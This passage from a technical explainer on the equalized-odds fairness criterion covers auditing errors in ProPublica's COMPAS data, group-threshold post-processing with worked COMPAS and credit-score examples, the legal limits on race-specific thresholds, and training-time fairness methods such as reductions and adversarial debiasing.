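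Mistakes in guessing people's groups can make the measured gap too large or too small if they are related to the classifier's decisions. For example, if the auditor's guess about race and the risk score both rely on neighbourhood, the people guessed to be Black may have higher scores than Black people in general, and the audit will exaggerate the gap. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2022) derives upper limits on the true violation that an auditor can compute without knowing people's real groups. These limits equal the worst violation possible under the paper's assumptions. A regulator can therefore clear a classifier if its limit is acceptably low, but a high limit doesn't show that the classifier is unfair.

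Errors in the labels are harder to deal with. Some are clerical. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and in a random sample of 400 cases it found errors in 3.75%. Others come from what the label records, because an arrest is only a substitute for an offence. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 people, of whom 400 commit an offence. A classifier flags 70% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds for actual offences. But police arrest 80% of offenders in group A and only 40% in group B, regardless of the flags:

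| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest on record | 680 | 840 |
| Of these, offenders who escaped arrest | 80 | 240 |
| Flagged, with no arrest on record | 176 | 288 |
| Measured FPR | 25.9% | 34.3% |
| Measured TPR | 70% | 70% |

The audit finds an 8-point gap in the FPR that does not exist for actual offences. The classifier appears unfair to group B because police arrest its members less often, so many of its apparent false positives did offend. If white offenders in Broward County were likewise less likely to be arrested, the true FPR gap would be larger than 21.4 points. However, the example assumes that, among offenders, arrest is unrelated to the score. This assumption probably fails for COMPAS, because its scores depend partly on prior arrests and heavy policing increases both prior and later arrests. The direction of the error is therefore uncertain. A larger sample would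 not correct the error, since it only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Lenders have a further problem because they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### The cutoff error in ProPublica's data

A serious fault in the data sometimes leaves the error rates almost unchanged. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reports such a fault. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for a full two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this cutoff to people who did not reoffend but kept anyone who reoffended within two years, even if the county had scored them as late as December 2014. As a result, the data included 998 reoffenders who should have been excluded, in addition to the 2,253 who belonged.

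The extra cases raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. They changed some of the other measures and hardly affected the rest:

| | ProPublica's data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Recidivism rate, Black and white | 51% and 39% | 43% and 30% |
| Positive predictive value, Black and white | 63% and 59% | 55% and 49% |
| FPR, Black and white | 44.8% and 23.5% | 44.8% and 23.5% |
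| False negative rate, Black and white | 28.0% and 47.7% | 27.9% and 48.8% |

The false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them, so the rate stays the same. The false negative rate is calculated only from reoffenders, and it barely changes because the 998 reoffenders removed had scored much like the rest. Of those removed, 62% had a higher-risk score, compared with 63% of the reoffenders who belonged in the data. Predictive value is calculated from everyone with a higher-risk score, whether or not they reoffended. The correction cuts the number of reoffenders in this group from 2,035 to 1,412 but leaves all 1,282 non-reoffenders, so the overall predictive value drops from 61% to 52%.

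ProPublica's finding about error rates therefore still holds after the correction. The predictive values in Northpointe's defence were too high, and the gap between them widens from about 4 points to 6. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues caught the mistake when they reanalysed the data. Error rates were robust to this mistake because it added too many people with one outcome without changing what those people were like. They can still be distorted by an arrest label that puts people in the wrong outcome group.

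### Two situations that no such test can tell apart

Hardt and colleagues proved that an auditor who uses only G, Y and the score cannot always tell whether the score relies on race, even with unlimited data and correct groups and labels. They call tests limited to these three variables "oblivious", and their own two criteria are among them. The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In both, half the people belong to group 1 and half to group −1, and the outcome Y is also 1 or −1, say repayment or default.

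In the first world, group membership is directly related to repayment, and 88% of group 1 repay compared with 12% of group −1. The lender also sees each applicant's financial activity, X, which equals Y plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. X is related to the group only through Y, so a score of X alone satisfies equalized odds. But the most accurate score is G + X, which is racial profiling because it adds a point for membership of group 1 and takes one away for membership of group −1.

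In the second world, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, W, and is 1/(1 + e^(−2W)). Group 1 is richer on average. The most accurate score is W, which ignores race but violates equalized odds. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to use race. The best score that does so is W − G, which subtracts a point from members of group 1 and adds one for members of group −1.

The two worlds produce the same data. In the first, the score G + X equals G + Y plus noise, so within each group it follows a mixture of two bell curves, centred on G + 1 and G − 1. Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution in the second world. The relation between score and repayment also matches. For someone in the first world with a score of r, group membership contributes 2G to the log-odds of repayment and financial activity contributes 2(r − G). The sum is 2r whatever the group, the same log-odds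 as for someone with wealth r in the second world.

If the lender approves everyone whose most accurate score is above zero, the auditor finds these rates in both worlds:

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| FPR | 50.0% | 2.3% |

In both worlds, the score fails equalized odds but would pass a test of whether people with the same score repay at the same rate in each group. Neither test can therefore distinguish the profiling in the first world from the use of wealth in the second.

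Seeing the lender's inputs does not settle which account of repayment is correct either. Since W has the same distribution as G + X, a data set could contain all three variables with W = G + X in every row, and the data would fit both accounts. To choose between them, an auditor needs outside knowledge of what the variables mean and which of them influence the others, such as whether more wealth would have enabled a particular borrower to repay.

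## Repairing a trained classifier with group-specific thresholds

When an audit finds unequal error rates, the owner of a classifier can make them equal without retraining it. Hardt and colleagues showed how in a 2016 paper. Their method, post-processing, changes some of the decisions using only each person's group and existing decision or score. Setting it up requires only counts by group, decision and outcome, such as those in the COMPAS table.

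### The error rates each group can reach

Suppose the classifier gives only a yes or a no. For each group, the repair then has two settings. One is p, the probability that a positive decision stays positive, and the other is q, the probability that a negative decision becomes positive. The group's new error rates are

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR).

With p = 1 and q = 0, nothing changes. With both at 0, everyone gets a negative decision, so both rates are 0. With both at 1, everyone gets a positive decision, so both rates are 1. With p = 0 and q = 1, every decision flips, and the rates become 1 − FPR and 1 − TPR. On the axes of an ROC curve, these four cases are the corners of a parallelogram, and intermediate values of p and q reach every point inside it. A repair that uses only the decision and the group can't reach a point outside it, because they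 provide no further information about who will have the positive outcome.

Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, which must lie inside every group's parallelogram. The parallelograms always overlap, since each contains the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where decisions are unrelated to outcomes. The useful points are on the upper-left edge of the overlap, where the TPR is as high as possible for a given FPR. Choosing among them requires weighing false positives against false negatives.

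Hardt and colleagues find the point with the lowest expected loss from mistakes by solving a linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. With two groups there are four unknowns, a p and a q for each group. One equation makes the groups' new FPRs equal, another makes their new TPRs equal, and every unknown has to stay between 0 and 1.

### The repair worked on COMPAS

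The upper edge of the region for Black defendants runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to their current rates, an FPR of 44.8% and a TPR of 72.0%, and then in another to (100%, 100%). The edge for white defendants has the same endpoints but passes through their current rates, an FPR of 23.5% and a TPR of 52.3%. The two edges cross at an FPR of 38.3% and a TPR of 61.6%. If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, this crossing is the best point the groups can share.

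To bring the Black FPR down from 44.8% to 38.3%, the county would keep 85.5% of the higher-risk ratings given to Black defendants and relabel a random 14.5% as low. To bring the white FPR up from 23.5% to 38.3%, it would relabel as higher risk a random 19.4% of the white defendants with low ratings. The same relabelling brings both TPRs to 61.6%. Applied to ProPublica's counts, the repair has these expected results:

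| | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 44.8% | 38.3% | 23.5% | 38.3% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 61.6% | 52.3% | 61.6% |
| Higher-risk rating, did not reoffend | 805 | 688 | 349 | 570 |
| Low rating, reoffended | 532 | 731 | 461 | 371 |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 61.6% | 67.0% | 61.6% |

Total mistakes rise from 2,147 to about 2,360. Among people who did not reoffend, 117 fewer Black defendants get a higher-risk rating, but 221 more white defendants do. The repair also does not reconcile equal error rates with predictive parity, a limit that *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes for randomized post-processing in general. After the repair, a higher-risk rating would be correct for 63% of the Black defendants who receive one, but only 51% of the white defendants who do.

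The result depends heavily on how the two errors are weighted. The crossing point is optimal as long as a false positive counts between 0.54 and 1.40 times as much as a missed reoffender. Above 1.40, the program rates everyone low, which satisfies equalized odds but makes the score useless. The result also depends on errors in the data. Barenstein's correction, which removes reoffenders whom ProPublica should have excluded, moves the crossing point only slightly, to about 37% and 60%. But it leaves so many fewer reoffenders in the data that rating everyone low becomes narrowly optimal even when both errors count equally.

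A county could also reduce the gap without eliminating it. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, give a version of the linear program that allows differences up to a chosen limit. If the limit for COMPAS were 10 percentage points in each rate, the county would relabel 6% of the higher-risk ratings of Black defendants and 11% of the low ratings of white defendants. That would add about 111 mistakes, compared with 214 for exact equality.

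### Who pays for equality

Most of the new false positives are white defendants whom the original rating had classified correctly. Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy reaches equality by making the better-off group worse off. Applying equalized odds to COMPAS does some of this, though it also helps Black defendants who would not reoffend.

A repair for equal opportunity can harm one group without helping the other. For COMPAS, equal opportunity requires only equal FPRs, and there are two obvious ways to get them. If the county counts all mistakes equally, the repair with the fewest mistakes leaves every Black defendant's rating unchanged. It changes the ratings of a random 28% of low-rated white defendants to higher risk, which raises the white FPR to 44.8%, the same as the Black FPR. No Black defendant is better off, and 318 more white defendants who would not reoffend get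 a higher-risk rating.

If a false positive counts between about 1.1 and 1.6 times as much as a missed reoffender, the repair with the lowest total weighted error instead leaves white defendants' ratings unchanged. The county then changes 48% of Black defendants' higher-risk ratings to low. This spares 384 people who did not reoffend from a higher-risk rating, but it also gives low ratings to 653 who did. Both repairs satisfy equal opportunity exactly, so the criterion is no basis for choosing between them. A county that cares about the harm to wrongly flagged defendants has to include that harm in the weight it gives false positives.

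The use of chance is a separate concern, because two Black defendants with identical records could receive different ratings from a random draw. Their treatment can still satisfy individual fairness, the principle that similar people should be treated similarly. In the version by Dwork and others, which Hardt and colleagues discuss, similar people must have similar probabilities of each decision, and these two defendants do. But a Black and a white defendant with the same rating and similar records would have different probabilities, so the repair does violate the principle between groups. It would also be hard to justify to the people affected, because if a judge detained a white defendant after the draw had raised his rating, the only explanation would be his race and bad luck.

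Random relabelling is also crude because it uses only the binary rating, so a Black defendant with a score of 10 is as likely to be relabelled as one with a score of 5. If the county applied the method to the scores themselves, it could limit most of the randomness to people near the cut-off.

### Two thresholds and a coin flip

When a classifier outputs a score, the natural repair is to give each group its own threshold. Separate thresholds can satisfy equalized odds only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at their endpoints, where everyone gets the same decision, or at a point with a poor balance between false positives and false negatives.

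Hardt and colleagues get around this by mixing two thresholds within a group. Everyone above the upper threshold gets a positive decision, everyone below the lower one gets a negative decision, and people in between get a positive decision with a chosen probability. As that probability goes from 0 to 1, the group's error rates move along the straight line between the two thresholds' points on its ROC curve. By choosing the thresholds and the probability, the decision maker can reach any point between the diagonal and the curve and, where the curve dips below a straight line joining two of its points, any point up to that line.

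The common region is the area under all the groups' curves. Its upper edge follows the lowest curve at each FPR, so the group for which the score predicts worst limits the true positive rate for every group. The decision maker searches this edge for the point with the lowest expected loss. Hardt and colleagues use ternary search, which compares the loss at two points, discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum, and repeats.

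The COMPAS error rates that Flores and colleagues computed at cut-offs of 5 and 8 are enough for a small example. With both cut-offs available, the upper edges cross near an FPR of 26% and a TPR of 53%. The county would reach that point as follows:

| COMPAS score | Chance of a higher-risk rating, Black | Chance of a higher-risk rating, white |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 to 7 | 43% | 100% |
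| 1 to 4 | 0% | 5% |

Chance now mainly affects the ratings of Black defendants with medium scores, and no one with a high score gets a low rating by luck. "Reject-option" methods are similar. According to the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), they change decisions only near the boundary, where differences in misclassification are concentrated, and are easier to combine with consistent treatment of similar people.

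Equal opportunity usually requires no randomization. Only one rate has to match, which for a lender is the TPR. The TPR rises from 0 to 100% as the lender lowers a group's threshold. If it rises without jumps, it takes every value in between, so each group has some threshold with a TPR of, say, 70%. The FPRs at those thresholds may differ, which the criterion allows. The lender therefore only has to find the TPR that costs it least and set one fixed threshold per group. When a score takes few values, as COMPAS does, the rates jump from one threshold to the next. No pair of COMPAS thresholds is likely to give exactly equal rates, so the county would have to accept a small gap or randomize at one score.

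Even without the coin flip, people with the same score can still get different decisions if they belong to different groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) objects that this violates individual fairness and amounts to "latent affirmative action". Hardt and colleagues partly agree, describing some uses of their method as "predictive affirmative action", but they defend it because it makes the decision maker bear the burden of poor predictions. The objection is strongest where the same score means the same risk in both groups, as it roughly does for COMPAS. It is weaker where a score understates one group's chances, because a single threshold then holds that group to a higher standard. However, equalized odds requires different treatment in both situations.

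### What the repair costs a lender

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003. The scores range from 300 to 850 and cover people in four groups: Asian, white, Hispanic and Black. Anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter.

The imaginary lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. One default therefore wipes out the gains from 82/18, or about 4.6, good loans. Hardt and colleagues took this rate from the customary cut-off of 620 for prime loans, the score at which 18% of people default on some account. They calculated the highest profit possible under each of five rules:

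| Rule | How the lender sets its thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | In each group, at the score where 82% do not default | 100% |
| Single threshold | The same score for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates overall | 69.8% |

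Using a single threshold for all groups costs the lender almost no profit, but among people who would not default, Black people have a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reverses this disparity. Equal opportunity removes it but costs the lender 7.2% of the profit, compared with 19.8% for equalized odds.

The extra cost comes from the groups that the score predicts well. The score separates defaulters from non-defaulters better among white people than among the three other groups. Suppose that approving 70% of non-defaulters means also approving 5% of defaulters in a well-predicted group and 15% in a poorly predicted one. Equal opportunity allows both figures, so the lender can still use the score's full accuracy in the well-predicted group.

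Equalized odds forbids this, because defaulters in the well-predicted group would find it harder to get loans than defaulters elsewhere. The lender has to choose a point under the lowest curve and give every group the error rates at that point. For the well-predicted group, this means ignoring some of the information in the score, for example by refusing some high scorers and approving some low scorers at random. If that group is the majority, the lender loses money on most of its business.

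Under equalized odds, poor predictions for a small group can therefore greatly reduce a lender's profits. If predictions are poor for 1% of applicants, they lower the maximum profit on the other 99% too, whereas under equal opportunity they affect profits on roughly that 1%. Hardt and colleagues found that equalized odds was less profitable for the lender than equal opportunity. It also led to more cautious lending, so non-defaulters in all four groups, whom the criterion was supposed to protect, had slightly more trouble getting loans.

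The percentages illustrate how the rules differ but are a poor forecast of a real lender's losses. Default on any account is far more common than default on a new loan, which had a probability of only about 2% at a score of 620. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the label because it shows the contrast between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

### When the repair is the best possible

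Post-processing uses only the score and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that even a method with access to all the data cannot do better if the score is Bayes-optimal. A score is Bayes-optimal if it equals the true probability of the positive outcome given everything recorded about the person, including the group.

The proof starts from the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds, however complicated. For an applicant from group g with a score of r, a new procedure picks a random person from the same group with the same score and gives the applicant the classifier's decision on that person's file. Both people have the same probability r of repaying, and once the score is known, the rest of the file holds no more information about repayment. The swap therefore leaves every error rate and the expected cost unchanged. Since the new procedure uses only the applicant's score and group,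 it is a post-processing rule that is as good as the best fair classifier. The same argument works for equal opportunity and any other criterion that depends only on group, outcome and decision.

No real score is exactly Bayes-optimal, so Hardt and colleagues also limited the damage from an imperfect one:

expected loss of the repaired classifier ≤ expected loss of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d.

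For any group, outcome and threshold, the share of people in the group with that outcome who score above the threshold may differ between the actual score and the optimal one. The largest such difference is d. If d is 2 percentage points and the loss is the share of wrong decisions, the repaired classifier makes at most 5.7 percentage points more mistakes than the best fair one. If d is 10 points, the bound is 28 points, which is too weak to be much help. In practice, nobody can measure d exactly, because that would require the optimal score.

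The guarantee is only relative to other classifiers that satisfy the criterion, so the repaired classifier could still be much worse than the original, or bad in absolute terms. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend investing in better features and more data first, and using post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

### When the repair throws away a good classifier

A classifier can make the fewest possible mistakes and still be a hopeless starting point for a repair. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed an example with a binary group G, one other binary feature X and an outcome that is positive for half the population. In one version, G matches the outcome 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time. Given the outcome, X is unrelated to the group. The true chances of a positive outcome are then:

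| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 97% | 31% |
| X = 0 | 69% | 3% |

Everyone in group 1 has a better than even chance of the positive outcome, and everyone in group 0 has a worse than even chance. A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible therefore ignores X and predicts the positive outcome for all of group 1 and none of group 0. It is right 90% of the time. But because it gives everyone in a group the same prediction, each group's reachable region shrinks to the diagonal. After any repair that satisfies equalized odds, the predictions must be unrelated to the outcome, and they are wrong half the time. A classifier that followed X alone would have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, and would be wrong 20% of the time.

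The example is consistent with the optimality result because this classifier outputs only a yes or a no, not a probability. A lender with the four probabilities in the table could set thresholds of 80% for group 1 and 20% for group 0 and approve exactly the people with X = 1. The classifier lost that information when it rounded its probabilities to decisions. Whoever trains a model should therefore keep its scores in case it needs repair later.

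Keeping the scores does not always help. Woodworth and colleagues also considered models with limits on how many features they use or how much weight those features get. Developers often impose such limits to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A model limited to one feature uses the group, because that predicts slightly better than X. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, and no choice of thresholds can recover the information in X. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that developers need to take the criterion into account during training.

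The example requires group membership to predict the outcome better than anything else the model could use, which is rarely true of race or sex in lending or criminal justice. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and medical survey data and found no sign of such failures. Post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every training method they tried. They suggest that standard methods already produce nearly optimal scores for tabular data, but they did not test images or text.

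### Using the group at the moment of decision

Post-processing requires knowing each person's group when the decision is made. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the 2016 method assumes the true group is known for everyone. This requirement is a practical problem where nobody records group membership, and it is also a legal problem, especially in the United States.

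American law prohibits group-specific thresholds on employment-related tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of these tests, or "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added the ban in 1991 to end "race norming", the practice of converting applicants' test scores to their rank within their own racial group. It's less clear whether a score that software computes from a résumé counts as a test.

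Lenders face a similar rule. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues to implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars lenders from considering a "prohibited basis" when they assess whether an applicant is creditworthy. Race and sex are prohibited bases, so a bank could not lawfully use the thresholds from the credit-score study. Replacing race with a proxy such as neighbourhood would not help, because the CFPB's official commentary also covers neutral criteria that a lender uses as proxies to favour or disfavour a protected group. Age is a partial exception, since a credit-scoring system may favour applicants aged 62 or older.

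Until recently, lenders could consider race or sex in special purpose credit programmes, which serve people who would otherwise be unlikely to get credit. A rule in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) largely ended this. According to the CFPB's summary, creditors can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define eligibility. The rule also states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without good reason. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading. If they do, a lender takes a greater legal risk by correcting unequal error rates with group thresholds than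 by leaving them uncorrected.

A county that repaired COMPAS with race-specific thresholds would also have to satisfy the Constitution. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications by government, and few survive it. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, trace how the Supreme Court has become more hostile to race-conscious remedies. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a promotion exam on which white firefighters had outscored Black ones. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), it sharply narrowed the use of race to remedy unequal effects in drawing electoral districts. Banks and colleagues warn that, under the reasoning of these cases, even retraining a hiring model on reweighted data to reduce a racial gap could count as discrimination.

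Legal scholars disagree about how the law applies to fairness methods. Banks and colleagues cite Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expect the law to treat most of these methods as affirmative action, and Pauline Kim, who argues that using racial data to remove bias from a model does not classify anyone by race. Kim's argument is hard to extend to group thresholds, because a person's race directly determines which cut-off applies to them.

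In the European Union, the Racial Equality Directive prohibits treating people less favourably because of their race or ethnic origin, but lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages. Whether a bank could rely on that exception for its own thresholds is unsettled. Data protection law also restricts the processing of data on racial origin. The AI Act permits such processing where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, provided the data are deleted once the bias has been corrected. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a method that needs every new applicant's race. Equal error rates also may not satisfy a regulator. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security observe in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) that many legal frameworks assess fairness by demographic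 parity, which does not require reliable outcome data.

Some developers avoid the legal risk by giving up group thresholds. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) uses a single threshold for everyone because separate ones conflict with the ban on disparate treatment (treating individuals differently because of their group). With only one number to adjust, the decision maker can rarely equalize even one error rate across groups without changing the score itself.

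## Training a classifier under the criterion

A developer can change the score itself by imposing the criterion while training the classifier. Training then uses each person's group, but the finished classifier doesn't have to, so it can avoid group-specific thresholds. The criterion is hard to impose because standard training methods need a smooth measure of error, and the error rates in equalized odds are not smooth.

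### Why error rates resist training

Most classifiers learn in small steps. At each step, a program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the training loss, a smooth stand-in for the number of mistakes, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so these steps lead to the best parameters from any starting point.

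Gradient-based training cannot optimize an error rate directly, because the rate is a step function of the classifier's parameters, flat almost everywhere. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend, a false positive rate (FPR) of 23.5%. A tiny change in the parameters shifts everyone's score a little, but usually nobody crosses the threshold, and the FPR stays the same. When one person does cross, the FPR changes by 1/1,488, or 0.07 percentage points.

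Even with the steps smoothed out, the set of classifiers satisfying equalized odds is not convex, so a classifier midway between two fair ones can be unfair. With COMPAS, a cut-off of 1 marks everyone as higher risk and a cut-off of 11 marks nobody, so both satisfy equalized odds, but the cut-off halfway between them, 6, does not. A program that searches such a set by making small improvements can get stuck far from the best fair classifier.

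### Constraining the distance instead of the rate

Zafar and colleagues replaced the error rates with a quantity that changes gradually. Let d be a person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the side where the classifier predicts Ŷ = 1. For each false positive, set e = d, and for everyone else set e = 0. With two groups coded 0 and 1, training minimizes the usual loss under the condition that

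| (1/N) Σ (Gᵢ − Ḡ) eᵢ | ≤ c,

where Ḡ is the share of people in group 1 and c is a small tolerance. The left-hand side is the covariance between group and e. It is zero when e has the same average in both groups. A second condition of the same form covers false negatives.

The covariance constraint can be satisfied even when the error rates differ. Suppose two groups of the same size each have 100 people who did not reoffend. One group has 20 false positives, each at a distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the other has 10, each at a distance of 1. The distances add up to 10 in both groups, so the covariance is zero, but the FPRs are 20% and 10%. The averages also include people who reoffended, so a difference in base rates makes the covariance an even less accurate measure of the FPR gap.

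The new condition is still not convex. For a linear classifier, each group's average of e is a convex function of the parameters, but the condition subtracts one average from the other. Zafar and colleagues use a solver that replaces the non-convex term with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. This tends to work well but isn't guaranteed to find the best fair classifier.

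They tested the method on 5,278 Broward County defendants, training on half and testing on the other half, with race among the inputs. The results are averages over five random splits:

| | Accuracy | FPR gap | False negative rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Covariance constraints | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Heavier penalties | 66.0% | 1 point | 9 points |
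| Post-processing | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

The "heavier penalties" method, meant as a simple baseline, retrains the classifier with increasing penalties for errors on the group with the higher error rate. On these data it did about as well as the covariance constraints, but on one synthetic data set its accuracy fell to 38%. Zafar and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to the small training set of 2,639 people.

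Imposing equal opportunity alone can widen the gap in false positive rates between groups. In another of their experiments, on a synthetic data set where one group was harder to classify, constraining only the false negative rate cut the gap in that rate from 14 points to 4 but increased the gap in false positive rates from 25 points to 55.

### Putting a price on each violation

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* keeps the actual error rates and turns the problem into a series of ordinary training runs. It requires each group's rate to be within ε of the rate for the whole population. For every group g and outcome y,

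P(Ŷ=1 | G=g, Y=y) − P(Ŷ=1 | Y=y) ≤ ε,

and the same with the two terms swapped. With two groups and two outcomes, there are eight such inequalities. Call the left-hand side of the k-th one vₖ. The method gives each inequality a price λₖ, which is zero or more, and combines everything in a Lagrangian, a formula that adds priced violations to the quantity being minimized:

L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σₖ λₖ (vₖ(Q) − ε).

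Here Q is a classifier or a random mixture of classifiers, and err(Q) is its share of wrong decisions. The solution is the equilibrium of a game between a learner, who chooses Q to make L small, and a price-setter, who chooses the prices to make L large within a fixed budget. Each round has three steps:

1. The price-setter updates the prices. Each one grows exponentially with the violations so far, so the worst violation soon takes most of the budget.
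2. The learner trains the classifier that minimizes L at these prices.
3. The new classifier joins those from earlier rounds. The game ends when neither player could gain more than a preset amount by deviating from its average choice.

Any training method that accepts a weight for each person can carry out the second step, because at fixed prices L is a sum of individual costs. Suppose a quarter of the defendants fall into each combination of group and outcome, and the FPR is too high in group A. The price on that violation is 0.1 and the other prices are zero. Flagging someone who did not reoffend then costs

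1 + 0.1/0.25 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.2 in group A, and

1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8 in group B.

The penalty for missing a reoffender is still 1 in both groups, so the learner flags fewer people in A and more in B. If the multiplier on the fairness constraint rises to 0.6, the penalty for flagging someone who did not reoffend becomes 2.2 in A and −0.2 in B. Flagging such people in B now reduces the total penalty, so the method has in effect relabelled them as reoffenders. Training can thus level down as the repair of COMPAS did, but this is harder to notice because it happens inside the model's weights.

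The result is a randomized classifier because a single classifier often can't meet the limits. When the penalty is just below some value, the learner's best classifier may have an FPR that is 6 points higher in A. Just above that value, the learner may switch to one whose FPR is 2 points lower in A, and no penalty produces a classifier in between. Using the first for a random quarter of decisions and the second for the rest gives an average gap of 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2 = 0. Mixing also removes the non-convexity, because a mixture's error rates are weighted averages of its members' rates, so any mixture of two fair mixtures is itself fair.

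With enough data on every combination of group and outcome, the final mixture is nearly as accurate as the best fair one. This guarantee assumes that the learner finds the best possible classifier in every round, but common training programs for decision trees and neural networks may not. The mixture can also give two people with identical files different decisions. To avoid this, a developer can train classifiers with many combinations of penalty weights and keep the best single one. For equalized odds, this requires searching over two weights with two groups, which is manageable, but six with four groups.

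In tests on four data sets, the reduction matched or beat post-processing, which sometimes made more mistakes at a similar gap.

### A second model that predicts the group

Neural networks allow a more direct approach. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a classifier together with a second model, the adversary, which predicts each person's group from the classifier's output and the actual outcome. The adversary needs the outcome because base rates differ. If men have high incomes more often than women, income alone helps predict sex. Equalized odds permits this, but the classifier's output must not add further information about sex. When the output no longer improves the adversary's predictions, equalized odds holds. Leaving out the outcome gives demographic parity instead, and training the adversary only on people with the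 favourable outcome gives equal opportunity.

The adversary receives the classifier's estimated probability, which changes smoothly, and not its yes-or-no decision. Write g for the gradient of the classifier's loss and h for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's parameters. Each training step moves the parameters against the direction

g − proj_h(g) − αh.

The first term improves the predictions. The second removes the part of g that lies along h, so that improving the predictions doesn't also lower the adversary's loss. The third raises the adversary's loss, with a strength set by α.

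Zhang and colleagues used this method to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| FPR | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining gaps are small enough to be due to chance. But the TPRs became equal because the classifier got worse for men. It recognized 1,840 high-earning men, down from 2,062, while the number of high-earning women it recognized barely changed, from 325 to 327.

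The method's theory is weaker than its results suggest. The proof assumes that both models converge and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape, but Zhang and colleagues concede that neural networks rarely meet the second condition. Training was also "hard to get right and often touchy". Early versions often came closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until the researchers increased α during training.

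*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) applies the idea to a representation, an internal summary of a person's data that later classifiers can use as input. It proves that the equalized-odds gap of any such classifier is at most the score of the best possible adversary. A trained adversary may fall well short of the best possible one, so its failure to identify the group does not guarantee that the gap is small.

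### Are the training methods worth the trouble?

Hundreds of papers have proposed improvements on post-processing. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of their comparisons contained one of two errors. The first was to compare methods that leave different gaps between groups. In the COMPAS results above, post-processing is less accurate than the covariance constraints, but it nearly eliminates a gap that they leave at 11 points. The second was to start from different underlying models, so a method could score better because of its model rather than because it was a better fairness method.

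Their remedy for the second error is "unprocessing". They take a classifier trained under a fairness constraint and choose the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good its underlying score is. They can then post-process the same score to any chosen gap in error rates between groups and compare classifiers at the same gap.

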